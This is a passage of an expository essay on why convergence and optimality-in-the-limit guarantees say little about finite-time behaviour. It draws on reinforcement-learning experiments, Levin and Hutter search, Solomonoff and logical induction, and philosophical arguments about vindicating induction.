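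The true gap may be far larger. If the second-best policy were worse by 0.1, K_opt would be 4 instead of 97. Someone who knew D could calculate that stage 97 is late enough, but the learner does not know D. The calculation wouldn't help much anyway, because the proof requires so many observations of each relevant transition. Even if ten-step runs were long enough to estimate the values accurately, its formula would give about 4 × 10¹⁷ observations in stage 2 and more than 10⁶⁴⁰ in stage 97.

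### Experiments that settle at stage 2

Palasamudram and colleagues ran ten trials of the algorithm on each of nine standard benchmarks. Policy quality settled at stage 2 in the median benchmark and at stage 2.3 on average. The table shows six of the nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | States | Optimal probability | Share of states seen | Stage when policy settled | Samples by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
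| IJ 3 | 7 | 1.00 | 100% | 1 | 55 |
| Dining philosophers | 956 | 1.00 | 46% | 2 | 35,487 |
| Rabin 3 | 27,766 | 1.00 | 3.9% | 2 | 453,868 |
| CSMA 2-2 | 1,038 | 0.50 | 93.1% | 2 | 569,282,328 |
| Pacman | 498 | 0.55 | 47.2% | 7 | 9,950,147 |
| Zeroconf | 670 | 0.00 | 14.2% | 1 | 11,732 |

These results are encouraging about how hard such problems are in practice, but they are weak evidence for the theorem. Palasamudram and colleagues called the number of runs the proof requires "astronomically large" and replaced it with one that grows with the square of k and with the number of states discovered. They also used a quicker test for whether a run is stuck, and stopped the algorithm when its bounds no longer narrowed by much. The proof does not cover this version. Even the original algorithm would guarantee very little at stage 2, where its guess, tolerance and failure probability are each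 1/4. Zeroconf does not test the choice of policy, because the best achievable probability is 0, so every policy is optimal.

The experimenters could recognise success because they knew the optimal value of each benchmark. Someone with an unknown environment has only the algorithm's output to judge by. A user who used the median as a stopping rule would have stopped five stages too early on Pacman. The bounds are more cautious, and in the dining philosophers benchmark they began to converge only around stage 16, long after the policy had settled.

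But before K_PAC the bounds can also be narrow and wrong, as they can when a designer assumes too large a value for the smallest probability. An agent might have only a one-in-a-million chance of leaving its starting state on each try. Stage 10 would then require about 16,000 samples of each action, if the failure probability is divided equally among the proof's three sources of error. An implementation that took only this many would have a 97% chance of seeing no exit and setting both bounds to 0, although the optimal value may be 1. By stage 20, the requirement is about 31 million samples per action, which would almost certainly reveal the error. Until then, the output would look just like the correct output for Zeroconf, where the algorithm had seen only 14.2% of the states.

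### Doing without a model

Chang and Bansal's algorithm, Quasar, is Q-learning without a discount factor. Target states have a fixed value of 1 and other final states a fixed value of 0. Each step moves the estimate for the last action towards the value of the state it led to. Quasar needs neither a guess for the smallest probability nor a model of the environment. For Rabin 3, a full table of transition probabilities would have almost 28,000 times as many entries as Quasar's table of action values.

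Ordinary Q-learning converges because the discount factor shrinks errors at every update. Chang and Bansal show that the expected time until the run ends can serve the same purpose, if the agent cannot circle forever in any region before the end. The learner doesn't need to know this expected time. Collapsing each such region into a single state makes any finite MDP satisfy the no-circling condition, but this requires knowing which transitions are possible, and a learner in an unknown environment may take arbitrarily long to find out.

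One version of Quasar waits until a run has ended, then updates its estimates backwards from the last step. It reached the optimal value on every benchmark that Chang and Bansal tried, with orders of magnitude fewer samples than the earlier model-based method. When the optimal probability is 1, one successful run is enough to make the estimate for the starting state exactly right, but a lucky first run would produce the same estimate if the true probability were 0.01.

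Quasar's stopping rule has the opposite problem, because it can stop the algorithm too early. The basic version stops when no estimate changes by more than a set amount during a run. All the estimates for unfinished runs start at 0, so if the first run ends in failure, nothing changes and the algorithm as Chang and Bansal published it stops after that run. Their theorem describes what would happen if it continued forever.

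## Optimality in the limit of computing time

In most of the cases so far, the wait was for more data. But a program can have all the data it needs and still lack the answer because it hasn't computed for long enough. For example, a 600-digit number determines its prime factors, but finding them may take longer than anyone can wait. Theorists have also proved guarantees for such problems, as the number of computing steps goes to infinity. The waiting time now depends on the length of an unknown program or proof instead of an unknown probability.

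### Running every program at once

Suppose we have two algorithms for a problem and don't know which is faster. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, describes a simple solution in which we run both at half speed and stop when either finishes. This takes at most twice as long as the faster algorithm alone.

Leonid Levin's universal search, published in 1973, divides its computing time among all possible programs, giving a program of l bits a fraction 2^(−l) of the time. The programs are written so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of these fractions at or below 1. Most of the programs are useless, so the search has to check every output. It therefore suits problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as factoring, where the check is a multiplication.

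If some program of l bits finds and checks a solution in T steps, Levin search finds one within 2^l · T steps, even if nobody knows which program it is. So if a fast factoring program exists, Levin search is already an asymptotically fast factoring method, because the factor 2^l doesn't grow with the number being factored. The table shows the effect of this factor on a program that would take one microsecond by itself.

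| Length of the program | Slowdown factor | Time for Levin search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 1 millisecond |
| 30 bits | about 10⁹ | 18 minutes |
| 50 bits | about 10¹⁵ | 36 years |
| 100 bits | about 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

Fifty bits is about six characters of text. *The program is still there* (2026) restates the bound in terms of Levin complexity, which is a program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. Adding one bit to the program's length lengthens the search as much as doubling its running time.

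The standard "optimal up to a constant factor" barely separates good versions of the search from bad ones. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) discusses a cruder version that runs the first program on a list at every second step, the second program at every second remaining step, and so on. This slows down program number 1,000 by a factor of 2^1000, or about 10³⁰¹, while Levin's method slows it down by at most about a million. But Levin's method is itself a program on the list, so the crude version runs it at a fixed fraction of full speed and is therefore also optimal up to a constant factor.

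### Searching for proofs

Hutter found an algorithm that replaces the factor 2^l with 5. It runs only programs that it has proved correct, so it doesn't check their answers. It takes a precise specification of the problem and does three things in parallel.

1. With 10% of its time, it goes through all proofs in a formal system. Whenever a proof shows that some program solves the problem within some time bound, it adds the program and the bound to a list.
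2. With another 10%, it calculates what these bounds come to for the input at hand.
3. With the remaining 80%, it runs the program with the lowest bound so far, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on, and switches whenever a program with a lower bound turns up.

Let p be any program that provably solves the problem within a provable time bound t(x) for input x. Hutter's algorithm then takes at most

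5 · t(x) + d · (time to calculate t(x)) + c

steps, where c and d depend on p but not on x. As an example, Hutter considers multiplying two n × n matrices. If some unknown method provably needs only about n² log n steps, the algorithm is at most about five times slower than that method once n is large enough.

The constant c accounts for the time spent searching through proofs. Hutter estimates it as 40 · 2^(L+1) times a term of order L², where L is the length in bits of the proof about p. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, c exceeds 10³⁰². The factor of 5 therefore describes the running time only for inputs on which p would run for more than 10³⁰² steps. The constant d is 5 × 10³¹ if p and the program that calculates its time bound have 50 bits each. When a user solves the same problem repeatedly, c is added only once, because the algorithm can save its place in the list of proofs.

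The restriction to provable programs is essential because some problems have no fastest program. Manuel Blum showed that for every program that solves such a problem, another solves it much faster. Hutter's algorithm avoids this difficulty by ignoring programs without a proof.

### Few errors, but endless computing

Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which supplies AIXI's prior, involves two very different limits, one in the amount of data and one in computing time. The predictor takes a sequence of bits and outputs a probability for the next one. It mixes the predictions of all computable environments, giving environment μ an initial weight of about 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ's probabilities.

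For the limit in the data there is a strong bound with a short proof.

1. The mixture contains the true environment μ with weight 2^(−K(μ)), so it gives any data at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives them.
2. Taking logarithms, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of μ by at most K(μ) bits, however long the sequence. (Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.) *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives this in three lines.
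3. At each step, the squared difference between the two predictions is at most (ln 2)/2 times the expected excess log loss in bits. The total expected squared error over an infinite run is therefore at most (ln 2)/2 · K(μ).

For an environment of 1,000 bits, this is about 347. The predictor's probability can then be wrong by 0.1 or more on at most about 34,700 steps in expectation, out of infinitely many. The same number holds for every environment of up to 1,000 bits, so the bound resembles the PAC guarantees that limit how many errors occur but not when. For example, an environment might follow one rule for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and then switch to another. Its program would still be short, because 10¹⁰⁰ is easy to write down, and the predictor would probably make a large error at the switch.

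Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, show how much this bound depends on the whole sequence being predictable. If a program of k bits generates the sequence, the probabilities that the predictor gives to wrong bits add up to at most about k ln 2, or 693 for a 1,000-bit program. Earlier work had shown that if every second bit repeats the one before it and the others are arbitrary, the error on the repeated bits tends to zero. For general rules that determine only some of the bits, Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that the errors on those bits, each raised to any fixed power above 1, have a finite sum, but their bound on the sum is exponential in the length of the rule.

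The limit in computing time has no such bound. As with the computable policies earlier, no program can match Solomonoff's predictor in every computable environment, because for any program, some computable environment runs it and outputs the opposite of what it predicts. A real machine can only approximate the ideal predictions by running more and more programs for longer and longer. As with Putnam's trial-and-error procedures, we can never tell how close the current approximation is.

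*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) examines how much computing time such approximations need. One of them predicts about as well as every short, fast predictor, but its running time grows exponentially with that predictor's length, much as in Levin search. Other algorithms keep revising their predictions for as long as they run, but their bound allows a substantial further gain only after a number of steps that grows faster than any computable function.

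An approximation can also be close to the ideal on average and still predict very badly in a particular environment. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers predictors whose expected log loss, on data drawn from Solomonoff's own prior, is within η of the ideal. In some environments, the total error of such a predictor can be on the order of η · 2^K(μ). If η is one in a million and K(μ) is 50, this is about a billion, while the ideal predictor's total error is at most a few dozen. The prior gives an environment with K(μ) = 50 a weight of about 10⁻¹⁵, so a predictor can fail there almost completely with little effect on its average. We therefore cannot assume that the error bound for Solomonoff's predictor also holds for a network trained to imitate it.

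Other work from 2026 looks for versions that run in a reasonable time. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes an efficient form of Solomonoff prediction, assuming that one can feasibly estimate the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a given time. This is a demanding assumption. According to *Learning with Simulators* (2026), being able to efficiently calculate the probabilities of a time-bounded version of the prior is roughly equivalent to the nonexistence of one-way functions. Much of cryptography relies on these functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The learner in *Learning with Simulators* avoids this calculation because it only has to draw approximate samples from the time-bounded prior.

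### A market in mathematical claims

Solomonoff's predictor deals with uncertainty about future observations. A mathematician may also be uncertain about a question whose answer follows from known axioms, such as whether a distant digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because under its rules anyone certain of the axioms must be equally certain of everything that follows from them.

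*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to all the sentences of a formal language. Each probability is treated as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 50%. Each day, a theorem prover adds sentences to a list of proved ones, and the algorithm publishes new prices.

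Traders are programs that try to profit from bad prices. On day n, a trader computes, in time polynomial in n, how much to buy or sell at each possible price. Its wealth depends on which sentences are true, so it is calculated for every assignment of true or false to the sentences that is consistent with what the theorem prover has proved so far. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

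Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader never has more than $5 at risk. By day 1,000 it has made $500, and its profit grows without limit, so these prices do not form a logical inductor.

The amount a trader buys has to vary continuously with the price. Otherwise, a trader could profit from the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" at any price, by buying below 50 cents, where the sentence is true, and selling at 50 cents or above, where it is false. A continuous strategy that buys at some prices and sells at others must do neither at some price in between.

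Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from this one criterion, including these three.

- **Convergence:** The price of every sentence settles down, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- **Learning theorems before their proofs appear:** Suppose a fast program writes out a sequence of sentences that are all provable, one for each day. The price of the n-th sentence on day n tends to $1, even if the proofs take far longer than n days to find.
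- **Learning frequencies:** Suppose instead that the sentences claim that ever more distant digits of π are 7, and that no efficient method can predict these digits. The price of the n-th sentence on day n tends to 10 cents.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues combines all the traders into one. On day n, it includes the first n traders on a list, each with every whole-dollar budget. Trader k with a budget of b dollars has weight 2^(−k−b). The algorithm then tries sets of prices one by one until it finds one at which the combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars that day, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Over all days, the combined trader gains less than $1. If any trader could exploit the market, the combined one could too, so no trader can.

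Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm's running time as "abysmal" but don't state it. It depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices. If the trades involve 100 sentences, there are about 10³⁰ ways to label them true or false, and the procedure as described checks every one for each set of prices it tries.

The weights also allow the market to make many mistakes. Trader 40 with a budget of $10 has a weight of 2^(−50), and the other traders' losses can offset at most $2 of the combined gain. The proof therefore allows this trader to gain up to 3 · 2^50 dollars, or about 3 × 10¹⁵. This limit doesn't set a date by which the mistakes must end, because a trader on a small budget has to wait for proofs to settle its open bets before it can place more, and the proofs may take arbitrarily long.

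No logical inductor, however it is designed, can come with a program that calculates, for every provable sentence and every ε, a day after which the sentence's price stays above 1 − ε. With such a program, we could find out whether any given sentence is provable by running two searches in parallel. One looks for a proof. The other looks for an ε for which the price is 1 − ε or less on some day after the calculated one. If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds. If not, the second succeeds, because a logical inductor's price for an unprovable sentence tends to a limit below 1. But no algorithm can decide provability in a theory rich enough to describe computer programs. As with the context-free languages earlier, the waiting times exist, but no program can bound them in general.

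*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory establishes no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computing a task will take.

### From beliefs to decisions

An agent could use a logical inductor's probabilities to choose the action with the highest expected reward. This is difficult because the agent also needs beliefs about what would happen if it took actions that it will not take. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids the need for such beliefs by judging an agent only on the rewards it actually receives.

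The agent faces a sequence of separate decisions. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent must meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the limit. Second, if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must test that hypothesis's recommendations, and the total amount by which the rewards fall short of the promises in those tests must grow without bound.

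Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payment of x and a bet that pays 1 if some distant binary digit of π is 1. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and predicts a reward of exactly x. This prediction is always correct, so the agent's own estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and predicts slightly less than 1/2. If nobody can predict the digits, the bet pays more than that on average, so the agent's estimate must eventually be close to 1/2 or higher. Since the agent is not allowed to overestimate in the long run, it has to earn the larger of x and 1/2 on average, and it can do so only by choosing the better option in nearly all rounds.

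The conditions also cover problems where payoffs depend on the agent's own choice. Suppose option A pays 1/2, while option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. No agent can always know the value of both options and take the better one, because whichever option it takes, the other pays more. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns to take option A in nearly all rounds, because a hypothesis that predicts a payoff of 1/2 for A is always correct.

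The agent runs an auction among the hypotheses. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis can't bid more than it owns, but every hypothesis receives a small allowance each round, so even an unsuccessful one eventually gets another chance. The agent needs more computing time per round than its hypotheses, by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. This takes far less computation than setting prices for a logical inductor.

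The agent may still learn very slowly. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, hypothesis i receives an allowance of 1/(n·i²) in round n. Suppose the first hypothesis reliably earns 0.4 per round and the hundredth would reliably earn 0.5. The hundredth can't outbid the first until its total allowance exceeds 0.4, which takes about 10¹⁷³⁷ rounds. Larger allowances would shorten the wait but let the agent overestimate its rewards by more in the meantime.

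Oesterheld and colleagues write that no theory could tell an agent how best to use, say, ten hours of computing on any given problem, so they ask only that it learn to choose well in the limit. Even in the limit, two agents that meet their conditions and play a game against each other can settle on almost any outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee for itself, including mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

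### The best estimate available in polynomial time

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) defines a limit in which the questions get larger. The estimator answers each question once, within a time bound, whereas a logical inductor revises its price for the same sentence day after day until the price settles.

Suppose a friend offers 10 to 1 odds that the number on a passing licence plate, 7614829, is not prime. You can't factor it in your head, but you know that about 6% of numbers of this size are prime, and you can see that this one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. This raises the probability that it is prime to about 24%. (Kosoy gets 22% because of rounding.) You should accept the bet, although you would lose, since the number is 271 × 28,099.

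To define the best possible estimate, Kosoy considers a yes-or-no question about inputs drawn at random from a distribution that depends on a size k. An estimator P has to answer in a time polynomial in k. It is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time estimator Q,

expected squared error of P ≤ expected squared error of Q + ε(k),

where ε(k) shrinks faster than 1 over any polynomial in k. The error itself doesn't have to shrink. If one-way functions exist, there are questions for which always answering "50%" is optimal, because no polynomial-time method does noticeably better. The expected squared error then stays at 1/4 forever.

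Kosoy proves that, under suitable conditions, optimal estimators are well calibrated and follow rules much like those for conditional probabilities. Kosoy also proves that they exist for a broad class of problems, under a different standard for the extra error ε(k). For these problems, one can efficiently generate random questions together with answers that are right on average. Kosoy's estimator tries every program of up to l bits on l⁴ such questions, then uses the program with the lowest error. This is empirical risk minimisation with programs as the hypotheses. With l = 50, it takes about 10²² test runs. The number of runs stays polynomial in k only because l grows like the logarithm of k.

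### Constants as an objection

These constants are so large that one may doubt whether the theorems are relevant to computing. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* illustrates why a constant factor can matter with the Olympic 100 metres, where even the last finisher loses by no more than a constant factor. It adds that constants above 2^500 are meaningless in this universe. Hutter's additive constant exceeds 2^500 once the shortest proof is longer than about 500 bits.

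Hutter presents the algorithm partly to warn about notation that hides constants. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, remarks that the notion of an optimal search algorithm ignores constant factors "completely", and treats those factors as what needs to be understood. Because people do solve hard search problems, he concludes that they must have some efficient and fairly universal way of guessing built in.

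The usual reply is that such an algorithm defines a standard and that nobody should run it. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use and compare them with Solomonoff's predictor. That predictor consults many experts, rewards accuracy and penalises complexity, and statisticians now routinely do this with fast methods. Hutter similarly notes that researchers have applied Levin search to some difficult learning problems despite its large constant.

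The reply is reasonable as an account of where ideas come from, but resembling the ideal doesn't by itself make a practical method good. Russell and Subramanian suspected the opposite in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They believed, without proof, that designs that are rational only when given enough time may be poor starting points for agents that use limited time well. The exponential errors described in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* somewhat support this view.

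A standard should also distinguish good reasoners from bad ones, and these standards differ in how well they do so. Solomonoff's bound does so to some extent, because a predictor with a total squared error of a million in an environment of 1,000 bits has clearly fallen short of the ideal. But *Solomonoff induction* (2026) notes that for any two of these universal predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other, so there is no single ideal to compare with. No finite record of prices can violate the logical induction criterion, because a logical inductor remains one even if someone changes its prices for the first billion days. Showing that a reasoner fails this criterion requires studying its program and proving that some efficient trader would profit from it without limit.

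## Whether long-run success justifies a method now

Philosophers have long asked whether a method's eventual success is a reason to follow it now. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that past observations do not logically guarantee anything about future ones, and that defending inferences from past to future by their past success is circular. In the late nineteenth century, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce replied that generalising from observations is justified because anyone who persists with it must eventually correct any error it produces. *Convergence to the Truth* (Lin, 2024) traces a tradition back to this reply.

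### Reichenbach's argument

Hans Reichenbach gave the best-known version in the 1930s. He considered sequences of events, such as coin tosses, and assumed the aim was to find the long-run frequency of some outcome. The "straight rule" estimates that this frequency is close to the one observed so far. If a coin lands H, H, T, T, H, T, T, T, H, the successive estimates for heads are 1, 1, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 3/7, 3/8 and 4/9. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* sets out the argument in four steps, roughly as follows.

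1. Either the frequency of heads tends to a limit or it does not.
2. If it does, the straight rule eventually finds the limit to within any chosen margin. This follows from the definition of a limit.
3. If it does not, no method can find the limit, because there is none.
4. So if any method can find the limiting frequency, the straight rule can.

Reichenbach called each estimate a "posit" and compared it to a bet on a horse, where the gambler acts as if the horse will win without knowing that it will. He did not claim that a limit exists or that any particular estimate is probably right.

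The argument is valid, but it covers only finding the limit of a frequency, which is a narrower aim than predicting the future. Reichenbach wrote that these were two descriptions of the same aim. But suppose a coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on. The frequency of heads keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, so it has no limit, yet anyone who knows the pattern can predict every toss. A defender can reply that these predictions are always right, so the straight rule would find a limiting success rate of 100% if we applied it to their record. Gerhard Schurz has developed this idea of applying induction to the track records of methods, but it helps only if someone has already thought of the pattern.

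### A million free answers

The main objection is that convergence does not constrain a method's early answers. Lin credits this objection to Rudolf Carnap (1945), while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002, revised June 2026) cites Wesley Salmon for it.

1. Take any method that converges to the truth, and choose any number N.
2. Replace its first N answers with any others, and leave the later ones alone.
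3. The new method also converges in every case where the old one did. It is right for good from step N + 1 or from the step where the old method was, whichever is later.
4. So for any evidence we could have today and any answer we might give, some convergent method gives that answer. A requirement to converge therefore cannot favour one answer over another.

For example, a delayed rule could estimate during the first million tosses that the long-run frequency of heads is 0 if at least half of the tosses so far were heads, and 1 otherwise. After that, it would copy the straight rule. The two rules disagree on each of the first million tosses. If a coin lands heads 702 times in 1,000 tosses, the straight rule gives 0.702 and the delayed rule gives 0. Someone who tosses the coin once a minute for eight hours a day would need almost six years to reach the point where the rules agree. Reichenbach's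 argument supports both rules equally, and would still do so if the delay were 10¹⁰⁰ tosses.

Reichenbach knew that other rules converge too. In the Internet Encyclopedia's example, the estimate is f + (1 − 2f)/n, where f is the observed frequency of heads after n tosses. After one toss that lands heads, this rule gives an estimate of 0. Reichenbach preferred the straight rule because it is simpler to handle, but he said this kind of simplicity has no bearing on truth.

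In *On Vindicating Induction*, Salmon tried to eliminate the rivals with two further conditions. First, the estimates for all the possible outcomes must be possible frequencies that add up to 1. The rule just described fails this condition for a die. If the first roll is a six, it gives 0 for six and 1 for each of the other five faces, for a total of 5. Second, an estimate must not depend on how we describe the outcomes. A rule that adds one to every count before calculating the frequencies fails this condition. After one roll of six, its estimate for six is 2/3 if we distinguish only "six" and "not six", but 2/7 if we distinguish all six faces.

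These conditions exclude many rules, but they allow one that bases its estimates on only the first ten rolls until the millionth roll, and on all the rolls so far from then on. Its estimates add up to 1 and do not depend on the description, because they are real frequencies, even when they come from only part of the data. Salmon also had to restrict the kinds of outcome the straight rule may be used for, because of a puzzle about emeralds discussed below. Salmon (1991), in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, acknowledged that most other philosophers had not found Reichenbach's arguments persuasive.

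### Convergence as a minimum requirement

A more modest reply is that convergence is necessary, though not sufficient. The Internet Encyclopedia argues for this on the grounds that a method that succeeds in the short run also succeeds in the long run. This holds only if short-run success means being right from some early step onward. A method may predict the first hundred tosses well and the rest badly, and that may satisfy someone who needs only a hundred predictions. Similarly, in the language class with separate blocks described earlier, a learner can keep to at most one mistake in a million steps, although no learner can guarantee that it will eventually stop making mistakes.

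Franz Huber argues in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* (2017) that we can justify induction deductively, relative to a particular end. Huber compares convergence to logical consistency, which we require of our beliefs even though it is not enough to make them true. Huber also considers it harmless that many rules converge, since logicians can likewise choose among several systems of deductive rules. But the usual systems of classical logic allow the same inferences, whereas the straight rule and the delayed rule give opposite advice for a million tosses.

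Still, the minimum requirement excludes some methods that seem sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers two hypotheses about swans, that all but finitely many are white and that all but finitely many are black. Suppose a learner adopts the first hypothesis and, in the spirit of Karl Popper, keeps it until an observation contradicts it. No observation ever will, because any finite number of black swans could be exceptions, so the learner would keep the hypothesis even if every later swan were black. A learner that switches whenever more than 70% of the swans seen so far have the other colour is eventually right in both cases. For some problems no method can meet the requirement, as Gold's theorem shows for languages.

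### Counting changes of mind

To constrain what a learner does today, we need a standard that also applies to its early answers. Kevin Kelly and Oliver Schulte, following Putnam, proposed judging convergent methods by how often they may have to change their answer before settling on the right one.

Suppose an ornithologist looks at ravens one by one to find out whether all of them are black, assuming that a nonblack raven will eventually turn up if one exists. A method that answers "all black" until it sees a counterexample changes its answer at most once. Another method might answer "not all black" after seeing only black ravens.

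1. If the ravens go on being black, the method must eventually switch to "all black". Otherwise it would never be right in a world where all ravens are black.
2. After it switches, a white raven may appear, and the method has to switch back.
3. So it may need two changes, however long it waits before making the first.

The same reasoning applies to Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Emeralds are grue(t) if those examined before number t are green and the rest are blue. After a million green emeralds, the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue(1,000,001)" as well as "all emeralds are green". In *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference*, Schulte (2005) assumes that either all emeralds are green or all are grue(t) for some t. A learner that answers "all green" until a blue emerald appears at number t, and then answers "all grue(t)", changes its mind at most once. A learner that predicts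 a switch to blue must eventually change its answer to "all green" if the switch doesn't happen, and a blue emerald may then force a second change. This argument doesn't assume that green is more natural than grue, and people who thought in terms of grue would reach the same conclusion.

The table applies this standard to five learners. Its last column applies a different standard, which Lin calls stability. A method is stable if it never changes its answer after reaching the true one.

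| Learner | Changes of mind, at worst | Can it give up a true answer? |
|---|---|---|
| "All black" until a counterexample | 1 | No |
| "Not all black" for the first million black ravens, then "all black" until a counterexample | 2 | Yes |
| No answer for the first million black ravens, then "all black" until a counterexample | 1 | No |
| "All green" until a blue emerald | 1 | No |
| "All grue(1,000,000)" until an observation contradicts it, then "all green" until a blue emerald | 2 | No |

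Lin proves that convergence and stability together exclude every method that ever answers "not all black" after seeing only black ravens. But the last row shows that stability allows a learner to predict grue for almost a million emeralds, because this learner gives up its first answer only when that answer is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point about a standard from Konstantin Genin and Kelly that counts only changes from a true answer to a false one. So whether we can dismiss grue depends on which changes of answer we count.

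The third row shows that none of these standards requires a learner to answer soon. The theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia relies on allows a learner to delay its answer for any finite time, so the Encyclopedia's description of minimising changes of mind as giving "a complete prescription" for the short run is too strong. Schulte treats settling on the truth quickly as a separate goal, which may conflict with avoiding changes of mind.

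The recommendation also depends on what the learner considers possible. Suppose the first nine emeralds are certain to be green. After that, either all emeralds are green, or they turn blue at the tenth and then either stay blue or turn green again at some unknown later number. A learner that predicts "all grue(10)" from the start changes its mind at most once, either when the tenth emerald is green or when the colour later turns back. A learner that starts by predicting "all green" may have to change its mind at the tenth emerald and again if the colour turns back, so the standard favours "all grue(10)" in this case.

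### The highest standard a method can reach

Lin generalises the idea by ranking the ways of converging to the truth and requiring a justified method to achieve the best one possible for the problem at hand. A uniform guarantee ranks first, but no method can give one for the ravens because the first white raven may appear arbitrarily late. Pointwise convergence with stability ranks second and is achievable for the ravens. Pointwise convergence alone ranks last.

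*Modes of Convergence to the Truth* (Lin 2022) applies this to a harder problem, where a white raven may exist but never be observed. The data may then be the same whether or not all ravens are black, so no method converges to the truth in every possible world. Lin therefore asks for convergence in almost all the worlds where each answer is true. "Almost all" here means all but a topologically negligible set. A set of worlds is negligible in this sense if, whatever finite data we have seen, some continuation of the data would rule out every world in the set.

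Among the worlds where not all ravens are black, those where the white ravens stay hidden forever are negligible, because after any run of black ravens there is another world where the next raven is white. A method that answers "all black" on seeing only black ravens is therefore wrong only in a negligible set of worlds, whereas a method that never gives that answer is wrong in every world where it is true. Lin combines the requirement that a method be wrong only in a negligible set of worlds with stability and one further condition to argue for concluding that all ravens are black.

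These arguments answer the objection as stated, since they constrain what a learner may conclude today. But the constraint comes from the added standard, and Lin takes the ranking of standards as a premise. Someone who bets on each of the next thousand ravens has little reason to care about stability for its own sake. A learner that changes its mind five times within the first ten ravens and is right from then on would suit this person better than one that changes its mind once, after a billion ravens.

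For coin tosses and other statistical problems, no learner can guarantee even stability, because an unlucky sample can always make it abandon the truth. Genin instead limits how far the chance of giving the right answer may fall as the sample grows. For example, it would be strange if a trial had a 90% chance of detecting an effective vaccine with 1,000 patients but only an 80% chance with 1,500. This standard would not exclude the delayed rule for coins. Whatever the coin, that rule is almost always wrong during the first million tosses, so its chance of being right is already too low to fall much. Excluding it requires a limit on the error at a given sample size.

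### Bayesian convergence

Several theorems show that a Bayesian learner's probabilities converge to the truth under broad conditions.

- **Doob (1949):** Suppose a chance process has an unknown parameter, such as a coin's bias, that infinitely many observations would reveal. The learner's probabilities then concentrate around the true value, except for a set of values to which the learner initially gave probability zero.
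- **Gaifman and Snir (1982):** Suppose the hypotheses are sentences in a formal language that includes arithmetic, and the observations would eventually distinguish any two possible worlds. With probability 1, the learner's probability for each sentence then tends to 1 if the sentence is true and to 0 if it is false.
- **Blackwell and Dubins (1962):** Suppose Ann gives probability zero to every event to which Bob gives probability zero. Ann is then certain that Bob's predictions about the entire future will approach her own.

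The philosophical debate is mostly about a related theorem that Paul Lévy proved in 1937. It implies that for any well-defined yes-or-no question about an infinite sequence of observations, the learner's probability for "yes" will, with probability 1, tend to 1 if the answer is yes and to 0 if it is no.

In all these theorems, the probabilities come from a learner's own prior. Suppose Bob gives probability 1/2 to all ravens being black, and probability 1/2^(k+1) to the first non-black raven being number k. After ten black ravens, his probability that all are black is about 99.9%. If all ravens are black, this probability tends to 1, and if they are not, it falls to 0 as soon as the exception appears. Ann gives probability zero to all ravens being black and 1/2^k to the first exception being number k. If all ravens are black, she remains certain that an exception is coming, and before each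 raven, she gives a 50% chance that it will be the exception. This doesn't contradict Lévy's theorem or Blackwell and Dubins's, because Ann gave this world probability zero. The second theorem implies that she was certain Bob would come to agree with her, and in this world he doesn't.

Bob can even say when he expects to succeed. By his prior, there is a 99.95% chance that his probability will be within 0.1% of the truth from the tenth raven onward, but only because he thinks it almost impossible that the first exception comes after that.

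Even a prior that leads to the truth in every possible world may do badly for a long time. Suppose Carol assigns 90% probability to the first non-black raven being number 1,000,001, 5% to all ravens being black, and a share of the other 5% to every remaining possibility. She stays about 95% sure that not all ravens are black throughout the first million black ones. The argument about unconstrained early answers therefore applies to Bayesians too, although they cannot change their answers without starting from a different prior.

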